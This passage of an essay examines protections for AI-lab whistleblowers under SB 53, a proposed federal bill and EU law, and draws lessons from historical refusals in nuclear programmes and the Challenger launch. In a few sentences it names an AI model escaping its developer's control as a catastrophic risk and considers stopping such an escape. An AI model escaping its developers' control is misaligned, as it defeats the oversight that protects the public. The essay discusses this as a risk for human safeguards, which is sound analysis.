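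SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Only listed kinds of incident count, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. The largest developers must give employees an anonymous way to report such risks and keep them updated on the response. Companies also can't use contracts to stop covered employees from making protected reports, so an agreement like the one Kokotajlo refused would no longer silence them completely.

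SB 53's special protection doesn't cover someone who trains models but has no responsibility for safety, though California's general law may still help. For the employee who saw colleagues skip a safety test, protection may depend on whether the test is in the developer's published safety framework. SB 53 requires large developers to publish such a framework and follow it, so skipping a test it includes may be illegal, and any employee in California who reports this to the state has some protection. If the test appears only in an internal handbook, skipping it may be legal. To be protected, a safety employee would then have to show reasonable grounds for fearing a catastrophe, and other employees might have no protection at all.

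Anthropic's employees gained another protection when the company listed its shares in November. If it misled investors about a safety test, Sarbanes-Oxley would protect employees who reported this as fraud. Such laws can have large gaps. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) notes that the Labor Department dismissed over 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases under Sarbanes-Oxley, many because the person worked for a private subsidiary. Congress later closed that gap.

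Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) in May 2025, and the Senate sent it to a committee. In June 2026, he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. A draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) also had a section on retaliation against AI whistleblowers. None of these proposals had become law by early December.

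The Grassley bill would fill the largest gap by protecting employees who report a serious danger without identifying a law that the company had broken. Gitau and colleagues support the bill, but object that it protects such reports only if the company failed "to appropriately respond" to the danger. An employer could point to almost any response, however weak, and argue that the employee was not protected. The bill also doesn't cover people at outside evaluators such as METR, or anyone who goes to the press. It doesn't list evaluators among the people an employee may tell, so it might not have protected Korbak's conversations with METR even if it had been in force.

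The EU's whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, and its AI Office has had a confidential reporting channel since November 2025. The directive protects people who report dangerous conduct only if that conduct breaks the rules or defeats their purpose. But the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, so ignoring such a risk may be a breach. The directive also protects people who go public if official channels have failed or the danger is imminent. This is more generous than American law, but a European court may be able to do little to help an engineer in San Francisco get their job back.

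### How the cost enters the decision

The employee who saw the skipped test could expect her report to spare 70 people, even after accounting for a 2% chance that managers would force her out and hire someone less careful. That estimate did not include the harm to her from losing her job.

Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported median pay of about $557,000 a year for Anthropic's engineers, roughly half of it in shares. Suppose being pushed out would cost an engineer $1 million, a little under two years' pay. Raising the chance of this gives the following results.

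| Chance that managers push her out | Expected number of people spared | Expected cost to her | Cost per person spared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 70 | $20,000 | about $290 |
| 10% | 30 | $100,000 | about $3,300 |
| 16% | 0 | $160,000 | no net benefit |

Retaliation costs her money and also removes a careful person from the lab, which lowers the expected difference. If the chance of retaliation is above 16%, her report does more harm than good on these invented figures, even if she doesn't mind losing the money. A report could still be worth making at that level of risk if it were much more likely to succeed, or if the person making it was about to leave the lab anyway.

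When a whistleblower forfeits shares, the money is transferred rather than lost to the world, because the company's other shareholders then own slightly more of it. The loss still matters because she bears it, and because morality may not require people to give up most of their savings for a small chance of preventing harm. Other losses are not transfers. An employee on a work visa may have to leave the country, and a legal case can take years. Even the Grassley bill's remedy of double back pay might not cover shares that the employee had not yet fully earned, since Gitau and colleagues describe the case law as unsettled.

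The financial cost also affects who speaks out. Haugen told the New York Times that she could manage without a salary because she had bought cryptocurrency at the right time. A colleague who had the same documents but needed a salary to pay a mortgage might have stayed silent.

Employees can reduce the risk by getting advice before they decide whether to report. A specialist lawyer can tell them whether a law covers their job, their concern and the person they plan to tell. It is better to ask before copying any documents. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a non-profit that helped write the analysis of the Grassley bill, connects insiders with lawyers, some of whom work for free. It also lets people question independent experts anonymously, without revealing confidential information. An employee who learns that the skipped test was redundant can drop the matter, having risked very little.

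Better protection could also make everyone who knows the secret more likely to report it. Suppose each of the five people who know about the skipped test became 30% likely to report it, up from 10%. If they decided independently, the chance that at least one of them did would rise from 41% to 83%. The chance that a person who reported it was the only one to do so would fall from 66% to 24%, but the public would be much more likely to find out.

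## What did individual refusals and defections change in weapons programmes and nuclear crises?

Some people in the history of weapons programmes controlled information, as an employee who knows about a skipped safety test does. Others controlled only their own labour, or happened to be near someone who was about to fire a nuclear torpedo. Historians have had decades to work out what would have happened if these people had acted differently.

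### Leaving the bomb project

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the Manhattan Project, the American-led effort to build an atomic bomb, because he feared that Germany would build one first. As Rotblat recalls in *Rotblat Account*, he was shocked in March 1944 to hear the project's head, General Leslie Groves, say that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. He stayed until late that year, when he learned that Germany had abandoned its own project. He then asked to leave and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

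The first bomb exploded in New Mexico less than seven months later. At its peak, the project employed about a thousandth of the American population (Ord, 2022, *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*). There is no sign that losing one physicist delayed it.

Rotblat's departure had little chance of prompting others to leave, because security officers forbade him to tell colleagues why he was leaving. They had accused him of planning to take secrets to the Soviets, and kept him quiet even after conceding that their evidence was worthless. He agreed to say that he was worried about his wife, who was still in Poland. Robert Wilson, who led Rotblat's research group, later regretted not leaving when Germany was defeated. He might have considered it at the time if Rotblat had been free to explain himself.

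Rotblat may not have had much choice about leaving. His biographer, Brown (2025), in *The physicist who fought war and cancer*, calls the circumstances "far more complicated" than Rotblat's account, though "no less noble". Wellerstein (2012), in *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*, summarises Brown's argument that Rotblat was partly pushed out. Groves was alarmed that French scientists on the project wanted to visit their old boss, a known Communist, in Paris. James Chadwick, who led the British team, could calm the dispute by sending home everyone who wasn't British, and Rotblat was still a Polish citizen. If Brown is right, Rotblat's refusal changed even less than it seems to have, since he might soon have had to leave anyway.

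His departure also slightly helped Britain's nuclear programme. Chadwick wanted him back in Liverpool partly because he had "a mass of information" about the equipment at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb. For several years, he taught nuclear physics to people he knew would work on the British programme.

Rotblat achieved far more as a campaigner. In 1955 he signed Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein's manifesto against nuclear weapons, and from 1957 he helped run the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War met privately. He and Pugwash shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. Some historians think the meetings helped persuade Soviet scientists that missile defences would fuel the arms race, and so prepared the way for a 1972 treaty limiting them. The meetings' influence is hard to judge, because both governments also had strategic and financial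 reasons to want the treaty. Rotblat also did not have to leave the Manhattan Project to do this work. He decided to campaign after hearing about Hiroshima, and some of the colleagues he met at Pugwash had stayed on the project to the end.

The United States and the Soviet Union both built the bomb despite several less famous refusals. Max Born and Lise Meitner, two leading physicists, refused to work on it from the start, as Marnham notes in *Shadow of the Bomb*. In the Soviet Union, Andrei Sakharov turned down the atomic project a couple of times before being drawn into work on the hydrogen bomb, according to the Nuclear Museum's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018). Pyotr Kapitsa withdrew from the committee in charge of the Soviet project after telling Stalin that its head, the secret police chief Lavrentiy Beria, was the wrong man for the job.

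Germany is the one country where a scientist's reluctance might have stopped a bomb. Holloway, a historian of the Soviet programme, describes the dispute over Werner Heisenberg, the leading physicist in the German project. Some people believe Heisenberg knew how little uranium a bomb needed and kept that secret, while others think he never worked it out. Holloway also mentions a view in between, that Heisenberg wasn't eager to build a bomb and so never tried to find out. When the armaments minister asked him in 1942 how much money he needed, he named a very small sum. The bomb would probably have been beyond Germany's wartime resources in any case.

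### A petition that Truman never saw

Leo Szilard, who had thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, stayed on the Manhattan Project and tried to influence how the government used the bomb. In *A Petition to the President of the United States* (17 July 1945), he and 69 colleagues in Chicago asked Harry Truman not to use it on Japan unless he first published detailed surrender terms and Japan refused them.

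Szilard didn't expect his petition to achieve much, but in *Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945*, he urged colleagues at other sites to go on record against the bomb "however small the chance might be" of influencing events. He noted that many people blamed ordinary Germans for not protesting against Nazi crimes, even though protest would have been dangerous and probably useless. His argument is close to the view that people can have a reason to refuse even when refusing changes nothing.

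Several people stopped the petition from spreading. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, talked Edward Teller out of collecting signatures there. At Oak Ridge, where the project enriched uranium, officers stopped its circulation as a security risk. Groves insisted that the petition go through official channels, which meant through him. According to *Unexpected Opposition*, he kept it until 1 August, five days before the bombing of Hiroshima. An assistant to the war secretary then filed it as secret (Nuclear Museum, *Leo Szilard’s Fight to Stop the Bomb*, 2016).

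Groves also had the results of a poll of about 150 Chicago scientists. Daniels (1945), in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*, reported that only 23, or 15%, wanted to use the bomb in whatever way was militarily most effective. Another 46% preferred a military demonstration in Japan, followed by a new chance to surrender, and 26% preferred a demonstration in America. Adding the three groups produced the misleading claim that 87% favoured military use.

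Truman would probably have gone ahead even if he had read the petition. His advisers had already recommended using the bomb, and in June a panel of four senior scientists, including Oppenheimer, had rejected a demonstration. On 26 July the Allies published surrender terms, which Japan's prime minister dismissed two days later. Truman could have argued that the published terms and their dismissal met the petition's main condition, though the terms didn't mention atomic bombs or say whether the emperor could stay. Historians still disagree about whether clearer terms would have ended the war without the bomb.

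The signers had more success after Hiroshima, when the bomb was no longer secret. Scientists from the project openly lobbied Congress against a bill that would have given the army a large role in atomic research, and in 1946 Congress put a civilian commission in charge instead. But many signers couldn't continue in weapons work because they couldn't get security clearance.

In 1941, Britain sent the Americans a report showing that a bomb was feasible. It nearly met the same fate as the petition, because the head of the American committee filed it away. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist, flew over to find out why nobody had replied, and took the results directly to Ernest Lawrence, an influential American physicist. Ord thinks this led to the huge American commitment that followed. Oliphant's trip may have changed the history of the bomb more than any refusal did, but it did so by speeding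 up the bomb's development.

### Two officers who may have prevented a launch

On the night of 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, the Soviet submarine B-59 surfaced with flat batteries among the American ships and planes hunting it. It carried one nuclear torpedo, which the Americans didn't know about. According to Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another submarine in the same brigade, searchlights and warning fire convinced B-59's captain, Valentin Savitsky, that war had begun (National Security Archive, 2022). Savitsky ordered an urgent dive and called for the nuclear torpedo, but a signalling officer was blocking the ladder down from the conning tower. In Ketov's account, Vasili Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, saw that the Americans were signalling rather than attacking. He called Savitsky back and calmed him down, and the order never reached the officer in charge of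 the torpedo.

Ketov wasn't on board, and the accounts conflict. Arkhipov spoke publicly about that night only once, in 1997, and said nothing about his own part in it. He described a dive and an attack only as things that could have happened. Peace News compares three officers' accounts in which Savitsky ordered the torpedo prepared while the submarine was still underwater, then changed his mind and surfaced. It concludes that Arkhipov probably helped change Savitsky's mind. It adds that Savitsky needed the consent of two other senior officers to fire.

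A disaster would still have required Savitsky to get below and remain convinced that war had started, his officers to go along with him, and the United States to escalate in response to a nuclear explosion at sea. Nobody can put a reliable probability on any of these steps. Still, Arkhipov may well have removed a substantial part of the risk within a few minutes. He was there largely by chance, since the brigade had sent four submarines and he could have been on any of them.

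Stanislav Petrov's case is weaker, although at least as famous. On 26 September 1983 he was on duty at a Soviet command centre when satellites signalled that American missiles were on their way. He judged it a false alarm and told his superiors so. Many who retell the story say he prevented a nuclear war.

Pavel Podvig, who runs the research project Russian Nuclear Forces (2022), admires what Petrov did but doubts this claim. The computer sent its alarm up the chain of command automatically, and at least three more command centres would have assessed it. Even if all of them had believed it, Podvig says, the Soviet Union would not have launched until nuclear weapons had exploded on its territory. At most, its leaders would have issued a preliminary order that made retaliation possible. *Stanislav Petrov* quotes the opposing view of Bruce Blair, another expert on nuclear command, that leaders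 with only a couple of minutes to decide would have retaliated.

Invented figures show how much the value of Petrov's report depends on who is right. Suppose Petrov had confirmed the attack, and each of the three higher centres had a 10% chance of missing the mistake. If they judged independently, all three would have missed it one time in a thousand. But they would have been looking at the same faulty signal, so the chance could have been as high as 10%. If the leaders then had a 1% chance of launching without waiting for explosions, Petrov reduced the probability of war by between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000. If the war would have killed 500 million people, his report saved between 5,000 and 500,000 lives in expectation, or far more if Blair was right about the leaders.

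### Klaus Fuchs and the Soviet bomb

Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist, went to Los Alamos in 1944 with the British team and passed its secrets to the Soviet Union, including the design of the plutonium bomb. The bomb was set off by implosion, in which ordinary explosives squeeze the plutonium. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, largely copied that design.

Estimates of the time this saved are fairly close together.

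| Who made the estimate | Time saved |
|---|---|
| Gordon Dean, head of the US Atomic Energy Commission, in 1950 | One to two years |
| Georgy Flerov, a physicist on the Soviet project | One or two years at most |
| A more recent estimate in History Today | Six months to two years |
| Holloway | About one and a half to three years |

Dean's estimate comes from *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*, Flerov's from Salon's *The spy who changed everything* (2017) and the third from History Today's *Catching Fuchs*. Holloway's is based on his judgment that the Soviets could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without spying, which Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995) reported. Flerov's and Holloway's estimates cover all the spies together. Theodore Hall, another physicist at Los Alamos, also told the Soviets about implosion, so Fuchs alone probably saved less time than those two estimates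 suggest.

The stolen design could speed up the Soviet bomb only if the lack of a design was delaying it. In August 1945 the Soviet Union didn't know where it would get enough uranium. Its scientists had found about 100 tons of uranium oxide in a German town, which the project's scientific head said saved a year in building their first reactor. Later, problems with plutonium production shut down a reactor for a year. If the plutonium would have been ready in 1949 with or without the stolen design, and Soviet physicists would have finished their own design in early 1950, the theft saved only a few months. Beria also suspected for years that the intelligence was a trap, so the project was slow to use it at first.

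The effect of the extra time is harder to judge. History Today considers it insignificant beside decades of nuclear confrontation. Some historians think that having the bomb made Stalin more willing to approve North Korea's invasion of the South in June 1950. If so, a year or two could have mattered a great deal, though the Communist victory in China may have influenced him more. Fuchs wanted to balance American power, but his exposure gave Truman another reason to increase it. Fuchs confessed in January 1950, and the revelations definitely influenced Truman's second directive on the hydrogen bomb, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025).

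### Secrets about a war and about germ weapons

Daniel Ellsberg was an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US military. In 1969 he began secretly copying a 7,000-page government history of the Vietnam War. Senators he approached would not release it, so he gave it to the New York Times, which began publishing extracts in June 1971. The history showed that successive governments had misled the public about the war. But by then about 60% of Americans thought the war was a mistake, and troop numbers had fallen by more than half from their peak. American forces didn't leave until 1973.

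Ellsberg may have affected politics more through President Nixon's reaction than through the leak itself, and he could hardly have planned on the consequences. White House staff set up a secret unit to stop leaks, and it broke into the office of Ellsberg's psychiatrist. Two members of the unit later organised the Watergate burglary, which led to Nixon's resignation. A judge dismissed the charges against Ellsberg, who had faced up to 115 years in prison, because of the government's misconduct.

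Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, later said he should have released documents in 1964 or 1965, before the Vietnam War escalated. He had also copied secret papers about nuclear war planning, which he meant to publish after the Pentagon Papers. His brother buried the nuclear papers for safekeeping, but a tropical storm made them impossible to find.

Vladimir Pasechnik ran a Leningrad laboratory in the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme. He defected to Britain during a trip to France in October 1989. Western governments had suspected that such a programme existed, partly because anthrax had killed more than 60 people in Sverdlovsk in 1979. Pasechnik told them that it was far bigger than they had thought and included work on plague. Margaret Thatcher and George H. W. Bush then pressed Mikhail Gorbachev about it, and in January 1991 British and American experts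 visited four Soviet sites.

Their hosts denied everything. Russia admitted to the programme only in 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, and three of its military laboratories have remained closed to foreign inspectors. Pasechnik changed what Western leaders knew, but Russia's money troubles and change of government may have done more than he did to shrink the programme.

Ken Alibek, the former second-in-command of the organisation that had employed Pasechnik, moved to the United States later in 1992. He knew more than Pasechnik about the whole programme, including its plans to produce smallpox and anthrax on an industrial scale, but Western governments already knew that it existed. Experts have questioned some of his claims about how far its research had got.

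### An engineer's warning before a launch

Roger Boisjoly's case comes from spaceflight rather than war. He was an engineer at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, and in July 1985 he warned his managers that failing rubber seals could cause a catastrophe. On the evening of 27 January 1986, with freezing temperatures forecast overnight, he and other engineers advised NASA not to launch the shuttle Challenger below 53°F (12°C). NASA officials challenged the advice. Four Thiokol managers then conferred privately, overruled the engineers and recommended launching. Challenger broke apart the next morning, killing all seven people on board.

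Allan McDonald, the company's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign the approval, so a manager in Utah signed it instead. The case supports the earlier point that refusing to sign off works as a veto only if nobody can bypass the refusal.

The engineers might have prevailed with a better analysis. Their charts showed damaged seals at both low and high temperatures, which made the link with cold look weak. They left out the flights without damage. The official inquiry found that seals had been damaged on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 warmer ones. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage is

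C(7, 4)/C(24, 4) = 35/10,626,

or about 1 in 300. Boisjoly had the right answer, and the figures to support it were available that night. His testimony afterwards helped the inquiry find the cause, and NASA redesigned the joints before flying again.

### Position, timing and scarce information

| Person | Who else could have done the same? | When did they act? | Who still had to act? |
|---|---|---|---|
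| Rotblat | Any colleague | Seven months before the first test | Enough others to stop the project |
| Szilard | Many senior scientists | Three weeks before Hiroshima | Officials, then Truman |
| Arkhipov | Perhaps nobody on the tower | Within minutes of the order | Savitsky |
| Petrov | Officers in three higher centres | Within minutes of the alarm | His superiors |
| Fuchs | Hall, in part | Four years before the Soviet test | The whole Soviet project |
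| Ellsberg | Dozens of people with access | Six years after the war escalated | Editors, judges and Congress |
| Pasechnik | Other senior Soviet scientists | While the programme was running | Western leaders, then Soviet ones |
| Boisjoly | Several fellow engineers | The night before the launch | Four managers |

The last column seems to explain the most. Arkhipov had to persuade one frightened man standing close to him, while Szilard needed help from officials who wanted his petition to fail. Rank matters less, since Szilard was a famous physicist and Petrov was only a lieutenant colonel.

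A last-minute objection helps only if the objector can still reach whoever decides. Arkhipov and Boisjoly both objected at the last moment, but Savitsky had no time to seek a different answer from someone else, while the Thiokol managers could leave the engineers out of the discussion. Boisjoly's memo six months earlier gave the company time to fix the seals, but no launch then required it to decide.

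Pasechnik's case shows that scarce information gives a person influence even without authority. That influence disappears quickly once somebody else supplies the same information, and it may not outlast the decision the information concerns.

### The refusals nobody recorded

These cases are famous partly because something dramatic happened, so they can't show how often individual acts succeed. Suppose 1,000 people refuse to take part in dangerous projects and ten of them change the outcome. If historians record nine of those ten and only 20 of the other 990, nearly a third of the recorded refusals will have worked, although the true figure is 1%. Hardly anyone knows the names of the Soviet scientists who, according to Holloway, declined bomb work and could not safely say why in public.

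Secrecy can hide successes too. The commanders left the B-59 incident out of their report on the 1962 voyage and tried to suppress the story for almost 40 years. Other officers may have prevented launches without anyone writing it down. A scientist who secretly slows work on a weapon looks much like one who is struggling, which is why the argument about Heisenberg continues. Scientists can also easily claim they were reluctant once a project has failed or become disreputable.

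The surviving stories tend to get simpler. Podvig warns that people attach convenient narratives to near misses, and Wellerstein makes a similar point about Rotblat, whose tidy moral story left out a diplomatic row. Space Daily's *The Soviet naval officer who refused to fire his nuclear torpedo* (2026) called Arkhipov the reason most people alive today exist in its headline. People don't retell the nights when an officer correctly dismissed a routine false alarm, though Podvig says false alarms happened all the time. If an officer had once made the wrong choice and started a nuclear war, there might be no historians left to compare the cases.

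### How similar are AI labs?

Ord advises treating the bomb's history as an account of a similar case rather than as an exact guide to AI. The two cases do have some things in common. Frontier labs keep their strongest models and many test results secret, so only a few people may know about a particular danger. Many staff also justify continuing by pointing to a rival, as Rotblat did until he learned that the German project had ended. An AI researcher is unlikely to get such clear news, because several rivals are visibly still competing.

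Competition also limits what a veto can achieve. Arkhipov helped prevent the launch of the only nuclear torpedo on his submarine. Someone who can shut down a model that is about to escape its lab's controls is in a similar position, because they can stop the escape whatever other labs are doing. But if the danger comes from the general pace of AI development, stopping one training run may only let a competitor take the lead.

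Employees can move between AI labs much more easily than Manhattan Project scientists could have moved to a foreign programme. This makes refusing less risky, because a dismissed engineer can often find work nearby, but it also spreads knowledge. Fuchs had to become a spy to help a rival project, whereas a researcher who changes jobs can legally take years of experience along, even without any documents. Someone who leaves a reckless lab for a competitor may speed up the competitor, much as Rotblat helped Britain. *Notes on Dark Sun* compares leaks from today's leading labs with atomic spying and calls computing power a major bottleneck. A lab without enough chips may gain as little from a stolen method as the Soviets would have gained from a bomb design without uranium.

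Lab employees are also freer to speak. Rotblat could not tell his colleagues why he was leaving, and Szilard's petition was classified. Jacob Coxon publicly announced his reasons for leaving Anthropic, and colleagues backed him within hours. A resignation today therefore has a better chance of influencing others, even if it removes no more labour than Rotblat's did.

The nuclear crises are misleading in one respect. Arkhipov and Petrov both argued for doing nothing, which was the safe choice. At a lab, doing nothing usually means that the training run continues or the model goes on sale, so a worried employee is more often in Boisjoly's position and has to persuade managers to stop. Petrov's scepticism about alarms could even be dangerous in someone who monitors AI agents, since the next alarm might be real. A lab could make stopping easier by letting the engineer on duty halt a run and requiring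 managers to show that the run is safe before they restart it. Under such a rule, McDonald's refusal to sign would have stopped the Challenger launch.
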